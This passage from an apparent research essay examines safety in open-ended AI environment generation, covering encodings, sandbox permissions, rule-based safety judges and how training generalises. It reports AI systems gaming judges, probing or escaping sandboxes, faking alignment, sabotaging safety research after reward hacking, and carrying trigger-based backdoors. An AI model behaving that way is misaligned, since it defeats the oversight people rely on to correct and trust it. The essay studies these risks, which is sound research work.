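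Clune suggested keeping environments inside a physics simulator mainly to make the search tractable and the skills relevant to the real world. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also restricts its environments, for a similar reason. A language model writes them as code, but within the rules of one game, Craftax, so that each environment builds on skills the agent has already learned.

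As a safety measure, Clune's restriction would at least apply to the right part of the system, the interpreter. It would rule out worlds with impossible physics and make behaviour easier for people to follow. But it would still allow much that is dangerous, since engines, weapons and computers all obey the laws of physics. Clune also wanted simulators to be relevant to our world, but the more closely a simulator resembles it, the more likely it is that a harmful skill learned there will work here.

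### Where the format does matter

The argument so far concerns which environments an encoding can express. People who build and check these systems also need to know how easily they can inspect an environment and how likely the generator is to produce it, and both depend heavily on the format.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a course contains a drop of more than five units. With POET's list, the tester can nearly settle the question by comparing a few numbers with the limit. With a CPPN, the tester has to calculate the height at every point the simulator will draw, which takes longer but always finishes. If the course is encoded as a program, the tester may have to run it, and it might never stop. If the ground moves in response to the walker, the answer also depends on what the walker does. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for answering such questions about arbitrary programs.

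Designers can avoid part of this difficulty by requiring the program to finish before training starts and to output plain data, as the Sodarace programs do. The tester then only has to check the data. This does not work for a bridge with moving segments, because its program has to keep running while the agent crosses. Designers could also use a language without unlimited loops, in which every program stops, but it could not express some environments.

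The format also determines what a small random change does. Adding 1 to the number 3,222,321 turns the program 1+1 into 1+2. Adding 256 replaces the plus sign with a comma, so the program no longer adds. Most random changes to the text of a longer program break it. In POET, by contrast, every permitted change gives a valid course. A random search through a universal encoding could therefore reach any environment in principle but would rarely find a complicated one that works.

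Lehman and colleagues tested whether random mutation and a language model could repair a small program that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd. They introduced up to five bugs by misnaming the four variables and changing one number, and all the bugs had to be fixed in a single change. The success rate of a standard random mutation method fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five it failed in all 100,000 attempts. If a random change had a 1 in 20 chance of fixing each bug, for example, it would fix all five only about once in 3.2 million attempts. A language model with 300 million parameters, trained on code changes made by human programmers, could fix all five at once.

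Encoding environments as programs calls for caution because a better generator can reach more of what the encoding already allows. When generators changed code at random, they could not in practice reach most of the complicated environments the encoding allowed. Language models removed much of that obstacle without making the programming language any more expressive. An earlier assessment could have been right about what a generator would probably produce, but it would not have been a safety bound, which has to cover unlikely environments too.

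Even the choice of commands can affect what a language model finds. Lehman and colleagues could describe Sodarace robots directly as lists of joints and springs, but they got better results by giving the model one command for adding a joint and another for adding a spring, because this looked more like ordinary Python. From most starting programs, the search found robots of nearly all 1,728 combinations of height, width and mass that the researchers had defined. It spread more slowly when it started from the square robot, because building heavy robots out of squares required loops or combinations of functions that took time to emerge.

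Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark that could measure such effects on safety. The experimenter divides possible results into categories and marks some as desirable and others as forbidden. The search must find good solutions in the desirable categories without finding a high-scoring one in a forbidden category. Running this benchmark with two encodings of the same environments would show how much the format alone affects safety.

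### What code can simulate and what it can touch

The security objection that environments written as programs might delete files or use the network is correct, but it conflates expressiveness with permissions, which engineers can control separately. Expressiveness is the range of worlds a system can simulate. Permissions determine what its code or agents can read or change outside the simulation.

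A system can be highly expressive and have no permissions. A language with arithmetic, loops and memory, but no commands for files or networks, can compute anything Python can, given enough time and storage. Its programs could simulate a city with a working internet but could not open a real web page. A system with very little expressiveness can also have dangerous permissions. For example, a single bit could encode a button with two settings, one of which deletes a hospital's records.

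The one-number encoding shows that the format does not determine what an environment is permitted to do either. The number 3,222,321 encodes Python code that only adds two numbers, but some larger number encodes a command that deletes files. POET's eight numbers are harmless to the computer because POET's interpreter uses them as measurements and never runs them as code.

Proposals for reaching Darwin Completeness sometimes combine an expressive language with permission to use the network and change the computer. Faldor and colleagues, for example, would let OMNI-EPIC download and install existing simulators as well as write new ones. Writing a simulator from scratch requires only an expressive language and enough computing power, so it could be done on a machine with no network connection. Downloading one requires network permission, and installing it requires permission to change the computer.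 Those permissions save a great deal of work, but they do not add any world that the language could not already describe.

Clune likewise suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet so that it could make tasks from real images, videos and textbook problems. This might also produce AI that understands people better. The internet would supply information that a closed system would be very unlikely to invent, but a saved copy of the material would provide much of the same benefit without giving the system a way to send anything out.

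Permissions can also differ between parts of a system. The model that writes environments might need to read a library of examples, while the environment's code needs only the simulator, and the agent needs only to send movement commands. Setting different permissions is easier when the parts are separate, as in SIMA 2, which uses different models to set tasks, act and assign rewards. *SPADE* (2026) contrasts this with a single policy that writes its own environments. Engineers can still restrict each role when one model fills both, but they must ensure that nothing the model gains while writing environments gives it extra access when it acts in them.

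A more expressive encoding makes permissions harder to enforce. If a sandbox has a flaw, a program can try thousands of inputs until one gets through, and a capable language model might write that program deliberately. A generator that can only choose a gap width has far fewer ways to find the flaw. Engineers who switch from lists of numbers to programs therefore need a stronger sandbox, even if they intend to generate the same courses.

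## Choosing tasks by what they mean

When an encoding can express almost any environment, a generator needs another way to choose which ones to build. In OMNI-EPIC, which writes environments as Python programs, language models choose by describing each task in words and then judging whether it is worth learning. This makes OMNI-EPIC a good test case for semantic control, although the models judge tasks on something other than safety.

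### How OMNI-EPIC chooses a task

The system repeats a cycle of six steps:

1. It keeps an archive of tasks, each with a description in English, a program, and a record of whether an agent learned it. The archive starts with three descriptions and can grow without limit.
2. It picks an archived task at random and shows a language model the most similar ones, including failures. The model then describes a new task that should be interesting and within the agent's reach.
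3. A language model turns the description into environment code. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. A language model compares the new task with its closest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it adds too little.
5. An agent trains on the task using Dreamer, the algorithm that found diamonds in Minecraft. It starts from the policy that another agent learned on the most similar solved task.
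6. A success check tests whether the agent did what the description asks. If it did not, the system revises the task, for example by removing obstacles. After a set number of attempts, it files the task as a failure.

Faldor and colleagues call the judge in the fourth step a model of interestingness. Researchers had tried to define interestingness with formulas, but searches produced uninteresting results that scored well on them. Learnability alone is not enough either, because an agent could spend forever learning to kick a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. A language model can judge interestingness without a formula because it was trained on a great deal of text reflecting what people find worthwhile.

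The success check is separate from the reward. For the task "run forward", the reward might depend on the robot's speed at every moment, while the success check only tests whether it has passed a certain point. The agent never trains on the success check, so it has less opportunity to learn to exploit it.

Much of the system stayed fixed. Every environment ran in PyBullet, an existing physics simulator. The agent controlled a model of the film robot R2-D2, which could go forward or backward, turn either way, jump or do nothing. The agent received small camera images and the positions and speeds of the robot's joints. Faldor and colleagues chose this robot because it learns quickly, and they write that the method would work with any robot. They suggest letting the system write its own simulators and training one agent on all the tasks instead of a specialist for each. They mention building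 a computer in Minecraft as a task that unrestricted code could define.

### What the runs produced

The longest run lasted 200 iterations and trained no agents. To save computation, Faldor and colleagues assumed that an agent could learn every task, so this run tested only the system's ability to invent tasks. None of the three starting tasks contained moving objects, but the system invented tasks with moving platforms, buttons, levers and moving obstacles. The tasks included kicking balls at targets, delivering objects to containers and crossing difficult ground.

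Five shorter runs included training. In the run that Faldor and colleagues show in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interestingness check discarded 1. The failures influenced later proposals. For example, after an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no archive and a version that had no models of interestingness. They measured variety by converting each task's text and code into a point on a two-dimensional map, dividing the map into a grid and counting the occupied cells. The full system filled significantly more cells than either alternative. It also did better on a stricter version of Enhanced POET's count of new, solvable environments, which adds the condition that a language model must find each task interesting. This second result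 is weaker evidence, because one of the alternatives had no model of interestingness to help it meet that condition. The grid count does not have this problem.

In a 2024 study by Faldor and colleagues, 50 participants agreed with the success check 72.7% of the time. The question was only whether a robot had completed a briefly described task, which is usually easier than deciding whether a task is dangerous. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a new study would probably find closer agreement. But the 2024 check disagreed with people too often to have served as a safeguard.

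### Interesting, learnable and possibly harmful

OMNI-EPIC's judges do not check whether a task is harmful. The interestingness check favours tasks that are novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile, and a dangerous task can be all of these. A language model asked for worthwhile tasks will probably avoid openly cruel ones, but that would be a result of its developers' safety training rather than OMNI-EPIC's design. Sheth and colleagues add that models of interestingness may not match human values.

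Other task generators have similar priorities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 overview, states that generated tasks must be solvable, diverse and matched to the learner's current ability, but does not include safety among these requirements.

The long OMNI-EPIC run also shows how much a task's description can differ from the code that implements it. In a task called "Construction Site Cleanup", the robot has to sort 15 pieces of debris into three bins while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. The program counts a piece as picked up as soon as the robot touches it, and as placed as soon as the piece touches the right bin. The bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them. Collisions with the vehicles slightly reduce the robot's reward but don't affect whether it passes. A robot could therefore ram the bulldozer repeatedly, push each piece of debris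 against the right block, return to its starting point and pass. No agent trained on this task, so nobody knows whether one would have learned to do this.

In another task, "Search and Rescue", the robot must find a person on the upper floor of a building and bring them to the entrance. A box one metre tall stands in for the person. The description specifies rewards for exploring the building, finding the box and delivering it, and a small penalty for bumping into obstacles. Neither the rewards nor the success conditions cover what happens to the box on the stairs. A judge who reads the title would approve the task at once, although it could teach a robot to drag a person down a flight of stairs.

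Semantic control therefore has to cover the program as well as the description, and Rice's theorem rules out a method that does this for every program. It also has to cover everything the agent does during the task. *Beyond Task Completion*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate computers, points out that the final state does not show whether an agent was careful throughout or triggered a hazard and then tidied up. Its task generator writes an ordinary task, then a second version with the same goal and a visible hazard added. Each finished task must pass safety, format and syntax checks. An agent trained on such pairs can learn to complete the work carefully, whereas one trained on unrelated examples of refusal may only learn to refuse.

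### Proposals for avoiding harmful results

Ecoffet and colleagues' proposed benchmark, which has desirable and forbidden categories, tests what they call selective discovery. They suggested building it from the innovation engine, an existing experiment that evolved pictures, sorted them with an image classifier, and kept the best one found so far in each category. In the benchmark, a search might have to produce a convincing picture of a school bus without ever producing a convincing picture of a revolver.

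Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the search could use relationships between categories to choose which pictures serve as parents for new ones. If pictures of drills often turn into revolvers after a few mutations, the search could stop using drills as parents. It would then miss some of the discoveries that drills might have led to, and the benchmark would measure how many.

Selective discovery is stricter than filtering, because a filter discards a bad result only after the search has found it. That is good enough for a picture of a revolver, but too late for a robot controller if running it is the only way to find out that it wrecks the robot. OMNI-EPIC's interestingness check comes before training, but its success check comes afterwards.

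Ecoffet and colleagues also considered asking people to steer the search. They expected this to be too expensive at scale, and suggested that models trained on human preferences might do some of the steering. Nobody appears to have run the selective-discovery benchmark since they proposed it in 2020.

Sheth and colleagues' constraints would act on the search while it runs. Keeping exploration close to known safe behaviour requires setting a maximum distance from it, ε. Engineers could define that distance formally in simple domains, but in domains such as language, a language model might have to estimate both how new and how risky something is.

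Sheth and colleagues do not resolve a difficulty with this constraint. If every behaviour that passes joins the set of known safe behaviours, the search can move as far as kε from its starting point in k steps, and its safety relies on every acceptance being correct. If new behaviours do not join the set, the search can never leave the original neighbourhood and will eventually stop producing anything new, so it is no longer open-ended.

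Complexity budgets would help a reviewer, since ten changed lines are easier to read than a thousand. But small changes can have large effects. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign in a reward function leaves the program the same length and can turn a task about avoiding people into one about hitting them.

Sheth and colleagues also propose a set of rules that the system must never break, with language models judging whether each artifact complies. They accept that no rules will cover every unsafe behaviour. To save effort, lightweight monitors could screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable judges or to people. Researchers have tested several related techniques in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the task is fixed. Sheth and colleagues suggest applying these techniques to open-ended search as a direction for research, and report no experiments of their own.

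### Tests on robots and written rules

The most direct test of rule-based judging comes from real robots that received their tasks from a language model. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes seven months of data collection by Google DeepMind in four office buildings, with more than 20 robots working at once. One model described the view from a robot's camera, and a language model proposed tasks involving the objects in view. The language model then received a separate prompt to reject unsuitable proposals.

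Both the proposals and the rejections followed a written "robot constitution". Some of its rules adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Others required the robots to stay away from people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. The constitution also included a reminder to the model that each robot had only one arm.

Ahn and colleagues labelled 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes and found 31 that the filter should reject, either because they were unsafe or because the robot could not do them. The filter rejected 17 of these, or 55%, along with 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 it missed all came from sessions in which a person controlled the robot remotely, and the operators turned them down. The researchers had asked for especially varied tasks in those sessions.

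They also set up five scenes with people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals, and tried several combinations of prompts. When they asked for unsafe tasks, the filter caught 34 of 36 with the constitution and 4 without it. When the model that proposed the tasks also followed the constitution, it produced far fewer unsafe ones, 15 out of 50. But the filter then caught only 67% of them, and 5 of the 30 tasks it accepted were unsafe.

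The numbers are small, but a plausible explanation is that when a generator leaves out the obvious hazards, the ones that remain are harder to recognize. If so, a filter's catch rate on obvious cases will overstate how well it works on such a generator's output.

A year later, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) described a larger test, which used language and image models to create undesirable situations from photographs of ordinary scenes and from hospital injury reports. A model then had to say whether an instruction was undesirable in its context. For example, picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for one clearing the dinner table.

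With the best constitution, which a model had generated from the data, the judge agreed with people 84.3% of the time. Constitutions written by people did worse, as did using no constitution. The judge still disagreed with people in about one case in six, though Sermanet and colleagues note that not every disagreement is a mistake, because desirability is partly subjective.

Some hazards do not appear in the instruction. *SayDo* (2026) uses 11 such tasks, set in a laboratory and a family kitchen, to test language models that control robots. In each, a colleague or relative makes an ordinary request, and the danger is evident only from a label, the records, the layout of the room or something the robot has just done. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person. A judge that reads only the request would have no reason to object to any of them.

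Models have tended to judge danger better from written descriptions than from scenes. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, a 2025 benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests models with text, images and video based on injury reports and on the operating limits of robots. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, summarizes the results as showing that models understood risk better in text than in video or action, and that none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body.

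A judge can also watch the scene while the robot works. *EnvTrap* (2026) trained a guard to do this, then tested it on hazards that GPT-5 had invented without seeing the guard's training data. In one, an object sits in the gap of a drawer and falls when the robot opens the drawer. The guard reduced the hazard rate for all three robot-control models tested. This suggests that a guard can recognize dangers it did not train on, but the test covered only two tasks, with 20 trials each.

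### What harmless tasks can teach

Even a perfect judge of tasks would not determine what an agent learns from the tasks the judge approves. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on puzzles that it set for itself. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever part is missing. For proposing a puzzle, the model earns a reward equal to the share of attempts that fail, or nothing if they all fail. It therefore earns the most by proposing puzzles that it can solve only occasionally.

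A filter checked that each proposed program ran, that it didn't use certain software packages that could damage the Python environment, and that it gave the same answer when run again. The second check concerns permissions, and a logic puzzle that passes all three would look harmless to almost anyone. The training improved the models' coding and mathematics, but one version, built on Llama 3.1, occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found alarming, and they called for safety-aware training.

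In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues then tested Absolute Zero models for safety before and after this training. Every model became less safe, for instance by complying with more harmful requests. When they repeated the training and measured safety every ten steps, it declined gradually. They found a similar decline in an agent that had practised using a computer on tasks generated to suit its ability. It clicked on phishing websites that it had avoided before training.

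These comparisons show that approving the tasks was not enough, though they leave open whether puzzles written by people would have done less damage, since any further training might weaken earlier safety training. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on agents that learn from records of their past work. Experience with harmless tasks alone made the agents less safe in risky situations, because it consisted of examples of completing tasks and so strengthened their tendency to act. Adding experience of refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

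The same gap exists for text as for tasks. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data could pass safety screening and still produce a misaligned model.

### A judge that catches 99%

Suppose a generator proposes 100 hazardous tasks and a judge catches each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance that at least one gets through is

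1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The judge would have to catch about 99.99% of hazardous tasks to have only a 1% chance of letting through at least one of 100. At 94%, the rate AutoRT's filter reached on deliberately unsafe proposals, that chance is 99.8%. An open-ended system never stops proposing tasks, so unless the hazardous proposals stop, a judge with any fixed catch rate below 100% will eventually let one through.

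A second judge would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two judges that each catch 99% of hazardous tasks would together miss only one in 10,000. But language models learn from much the same text and probably miss some of the same hazards, so the benefit would be smaller. Correlated mistakes also come in clusters. For example, a judge that does not recognize a certain chemical hazard will pass every task that involves it.

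The calculation also assumes that the generator does not react to the judge. Suppose there are 100 types of hazardous task, and the judge always catches 99 of them and always misses the other. If the generator picks each type with equal probability, the judge will catch 99% of its hazardous tasks. But if the generator is rewarded for getting tasks accepted, it will learn to avoid the 99 types that the judge catches, and more and more of its hazardous proposals will be of the type that the judge misses. The catch rate can fall towards zero even if the judge does not change and the generator has no intention to deceive anyone.

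Retries have a similar effect. OMNI-EPIC lets a language model revise broken code up to five times. If a generator could also revise rejected tasks, and each task got five independent attempts, the chance that at least one of the 100 gets through would rise from 63% to about 99%.

Developers of self-play training have already met this problem with quality filters. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) describes a model that is rewarded for setting tasks of medium difficulty, ideally ones that another model solves half the time. Rewarding difficulty alone often leads the first model to write badly posed or unsolvable tasks that only seem difficult. The remedy was to give the reward only if the task also passes a quality filter. This blocks the known exploit, but the model then also learns to satisfy the filter.

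OMNI-EPIC does not train its language models on the judges' verdicts, so the pressure there is weaker. But its archive influences later proposals, and a task that the interestingness check discards never becomes an example for new ones. If engineers put a safety judge at the same point, a hazardous task that the judge missed would enter the archive, and the system could use it as a starting point for similar tasks, which the judge would be more likely than average to miss.

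### Whether a narrow format helps the judge

Defenders of restricted parameters can reply that all this strengthens their case. They can argue that a narrow format and a judge complement each other, because a judge has trouble with arbitrary programs and endless proposals, and a narrow format allows neither.

A narrower format can reduce risk even if the judge doesn't improve. If it cuts the number of hazardous proposals from 100 to 5, the chance that a judge that catches 99% of them misses at least one falls from 63% to about 5%.

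A narrow format can also allow exact checks, as with POET's list of obstacle sizes. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its generator draws training scenarios from a compact space of numbers and chooses the next ones using constraints on that space, with a probabilistic safety guarantee.

Exact checks of behaviour become impractical much sooner than exact checks of courses, however. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) studies filters that override an agent's action before it leads to an unsafe state. One standard way to compute such a filter exactly does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. POET's walker receives 14 readings about its own body, so it is too complex for this method, however few obstacle sizes are allowed. For larger problems,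 the researchers trained a neural network as the filter, which made violations much less frequent but had no formal guarantee. They did get a guarantee for a simulated car, because a stopped car is known to be safe. That is a fact about the vehicle and its surroundings, and narrower parameter ranges would not have established it.

In the AutoRT paper, Ahn and colleagues compared instructions written by a language model with instructions from a template that combined a verb from a fixed list with an object in view. A hypothetical template with 20 verbs and 50 known objects would allow 1,000 instructions, which a person could review in a day or two. But only 52% of the template's instructions were feasible, because it produced requests such as "open keyboard", and a judge would still have to reject the rest. The language model's instructions were feasible 77% of the time when the researchers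 gave it a theme such as gardening, and 83% of the time when they did not.

A person who reviewed the full list would also have to decide whether to allow "wipe stove". The instruction is safe when the stove is cold and dangerous when a burner is on, but the template doesn't specify the stove's condition, so a person or a model still has to check it.

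## What agents bring into a narrow environment and take out of it

A language model that tells a robot to wipe a stove has already learned that stoves get hot, even if its template of verbs and objects doesn't include that fact. The older argument for narrow worlds, including Clune's point that Go-playing agents will never learn to drive, assumes that agents start from random weights, as POET's walker did.

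An inequality from information theory shows what changes when the agent does not start blank. Let W be a fact about the outside world, such as how to make a certain poison. Let π₀ be the policy before training, D the full record of training and π_T the policy afterwards. I(X; W) measures how many bits of information X contains about W. If nothing else feeds into training, then

I(π_T; W) ≤ I(π₀; W) + I(D; W | π₀).

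A trained agent has at most the knowledge it started with plus what training adds. The walker gets almost no knowledge of chemistry from either source, because it starts with random weights and trains on rough ground. A pretrained language model may already have a lot of knowledge when it enters the environment, and parameter ranges affect only what training adds.

The inequality covers only facts that an agent has to observe or be told. It doesn't cover theorems, which an agent could in principle work out in any world that lets it do enough reasoning. The inequality also applies to what an agent knows and doesn't predict what it will do, since an agent that knows how to make a poison may never try to.

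Researchers still train agents from scratch, sometimes with impressive results. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a network with 14 million parameters that learned the game Craftax in 20 billion steps. It made armour, cast fireballs and fought its way down to the sixth dungeon level, earning 71% of the maximum reward. Because all of this is knowledge of Craftax, a safety reviewer can infer what is in the agent from what is in the game. Nobody can do this with a language model that plays the same game.

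### Hide-and-seek with written playbooks

OpenAI trained the players in its hide-and-seek game from scratch. *AgentGarten*, a technical report that MirroS published in October 2026, describes a version in which the players are pretrained models. A physics engine tracks the objects and enforces the rules, and a neural network turns the engine's bare geometry into realistic video. The players see only this video.

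The game has one hider and one seeker. The hider prepares the scene, then the seeker takes its turn. Each player acts by writing short Python programs that move it around and handle objects, then looks at the resulting images. Neither player receives coordinates or sees what the other has seen.

The players learn by taking notes. Each side keeps a playbook of short files, each containing one lesson and sometimes code. Both playbooks start empty. After every round of five games, each side reviews its own programs and images, works out what went wrong and adds to its playbook, which the players in the next round receive.

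By round 4, after at most 20 games, hiders were using panels to build shelters, which took roughly 25 million games in 2019. By round 10, after at most 50 games, seekers were using a ramp to get over walls, which took roughly 100 million games in 2019. In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer and tried again.

The abstract presents this as a large gain in learning efficiency, but the body of the report cautions against reading the figures as a direct ratio. The 2019 agents started from random weights and had to discover what happens when they push a box. The new agents already had concepts of walls, ramps and shelter, and had to learn to apply them to what they saw. Their job was harder in that they received images instead of exact positions, but easier in that one Python program can bundle many movements and the players took turns. The report describes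 a single recorded run and compares only two milestones, so it does not show whether such players would go on to lock the ramps or surf on boxes.

The researchers used the same procedure in four other worlds, for four rounds each:

- Two cars had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge, and their time fell from 71 to 41 seconds.
- Two dogs herding sheep scored 60 out of 100 in the first round and between 87 and 91 in the others.
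- An agent keeping a pet dog engaged raised its score from 13 to 19.
- A wheel loader moving rocks in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and then 90.9.

With one attempt per round, luck could account for some of these changes, and the loader's scores suggest how much they can jump about.

Even with these reservations, the study undermines the informal safeguard of limiting training to keep behaviour simple. A designer might have relied on it because when Baker and colleagues trained agents with small batches, the agents never reached the later strategies in the time allowed. But a pretrained agent needs hardly any further training to find a use for a ramp. The set of policies Π in the safety bound therefore depends on the agent that enters the world, and an estimate of Π based on untrained agents can be far too small.

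The new players can also take more kinds of action than POET's walker could. An agent that writes Python to move a ramp might also write Python that probes the sandbox, unless engineers restrict what its programs can call. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside systems. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) reports that some observers blamed slapdash network security.

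### Minecraft with a head start

Language models had shown a similar advantage in Minecraft three years earlier. In *Voyager*, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to the game through a text interface. Given a description of the agent's inventory and surroundings, GPT-4 proposed a goal and wrote a JavaScript program to reach it. If the program failed, GPT-4 revised it using the error messages and the game's feedback. Programs that worked went into a library for the agent to reuse. As in AgentGarten, the model's weights never changed.

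In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the earlier language-model methods that the researchers adapted for comparison. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs. Comparing it with Dreamer, which learned from scratch, would be unfair to Dreamer, because Voyager used ready-made commands for walking and digging and had presumably been trained on a lot of text about Minecraft.

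The agent collected 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when GPT-3.5 did, with the same game, interface and library. A reviewer who had assessed the system with GPT-3.5 would have had to start again after the upgrade to GPT-4, even though the environment's settings had not changed.

Voyager is now a historical system, far behind the Gemini 4 Argon agents that killed the Ender Dragon.

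### Lessons that spread beyond the task

Training in a narrow environment can also change how a pretrained agent performs outside it. *TRON* (2026) shows this for ordinary skills. It trains models to reason about images in 520 environments with restricted parameters, each of which generates puzzles from set ranges of values and checks the answers exactly. The paper sorts the environments into five groups by the ability they exercise and trains some models on a single group. The gains depended more on the ability a test required than on how closely it resembled the training puzzles, so a model could improve on tests that looked quite different. No one could have predicted which tests those were from a list of the permitted shapes and sizes.

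Bad behavior learned on a narrow task can generalize more widely than skills do. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%.

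Two control experiments help explain the result. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the user's request gave a legitimate reason for them, such as a computer security class. Since the insecure answers were the same with or without that reason, the code alone cannot have caused the misalignment. A plausible explanation is that the original model learned something like a willingness to harm the user, and that including a legitimate reason prevented this. Checking only the format or the answers would have missed the difference.

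Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a marker appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers mainly when the marker was present, so it would have seemed fine to a tester who did not know about the marker.

These models learned by imitating examples rather than by acting in an environment for reward. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, comes closer to that setting. The researchers gave a pretrained model additional documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit with the code for success before the tests can run. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because they allowed such cheating.

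At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it got worse on every test of misalignment the researchers ran. Half of its responses to questions about its goals contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When given a safety research codebase to work on, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training with chat conversations then made it behave well in chats, but it stayed misaligned in some agentic tasks.

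The environments rewarded only passing tests, and none required sabotage or deception about goals. On this evidence, a designer could check every task in the training set, find nothing worse than a programming exercise that was easy to cheat on, and still produce a model that undermines safety research.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated almost all the time. The environments and the cheating were essentially the same with and without the prompt, yet the resulting models differed greatly. This is a clear case in which the environment's settings did not determine what an agent took away from it.

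Both studies tested for problems under conditions that made them easier to find. Anthropic's researchers supplied the descriptions of the tricks and picked environments with known weaknesses, and Betley and colleagues used only flawed code. The results show that narrow training can have broad effects, but are weaker evidence of how often it does. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* adds that models need no instruction to find loopholes. In four small games, models often learned to exploit flaws such as a misleading score, a reward they could tamper with and a chance to grade themselves.

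Good behaviour can also spread beyond the training tasks. OpenAI trained models by reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits, and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure. So generalisation from a narrow set of tasks is not dangerous in itself. The risk depends on what the model learns, which designers cannot yet reliably predict from the tasks.

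### Why varied training might carry more risk

Defenders of narrow environments can answer that models generalize less from narrow training, and there is good evidence for this. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on 500 distinct examples of insecure code became less misaligned than models trained on 6,000 for the same number of steps.

The same is true of skills. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) kept a simulated world fixed and varied one feature of its tasks at a time. More variety in the first set of tasks always gave agents a better start on a second set. In a test with continuous movements, the transfer score (higher is better) rose from about −0.95 with one training variant to −0.5 with 1,000.

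The study also measured how learning the second set affected performance on the first. The effect depended on which feature varied, as it did with the walls in hide-and-seek. Varying the topology of the tasks helped markedly, but varying the layouts or the assignment of objects made no visible difference.

If variety makes useful skills more general, it may also make unwanted motives more general. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is seeking reward, in which a model tries to work out what the grader will score highly and supplies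 that, whatever the task was meant to be.

An earlier and simpler model, in the essay *Physics of RL*, shows how such an effect could arise. Suppose every attempt at a task is one of two kinds. In the first, the model reasons about how it will be graded and acts on that. In the second, it just does the task, using whatever it has learned about that environment. Let p be the share of attempts of the first kind, and let r₁ and r₀ be the average rewards of the two kinds. The core of the model resembles an equation that biologists use for natural selection:

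dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

During training, a model will think about the grader more often if attempts that do so earn more reward than attempts that don't. Both kinds of attempt improve in proportion to how often the model uses them, and both can eventually earn the same maximum reward. An early lead therefore matters, because the kind that is ahead gets more practice.

In a single environment, a local trick may win. If the exit of a maze is always on the left, a model can learn to turn left and has nothing to gain from thinking about the grader. But the trick is useless in a spelling test, while the habit of asking what the grader checks is useful in both. Suppose that practice in one environment counts for a fraction c in each of the others, and that these contributions add up. With N environments, learning speeds up by a factor of

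1 + (N − 1)c.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0.1 for reward-seeking and 0 for local tricks. With 100 environments, reward-seeking improves 10.9 times as fast as it would with one, while each local trick improves no faster.

The essay's simulations led to a rough scaling law. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate by the end, and the boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The essay assumes that training continues until nothing more changes. Holding computing power fixed, as in the prediction by van der Weij and colleagues, should if anything strengthen the effect. An agent can easily learn to turn left from 10,000 attempts in one maze. If those attempts are spread over 1,000 environments, it has only ten to learn each local trick, but it can use all 10,000 to learn a habit that applies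 everywhere.

A designer who took this seriously would have a reason to prefer narrow training. Narrow environments may still contain something harmful, but they leave a model less to gain from general strategies. This is probably the best argument for restriction in the newer research.

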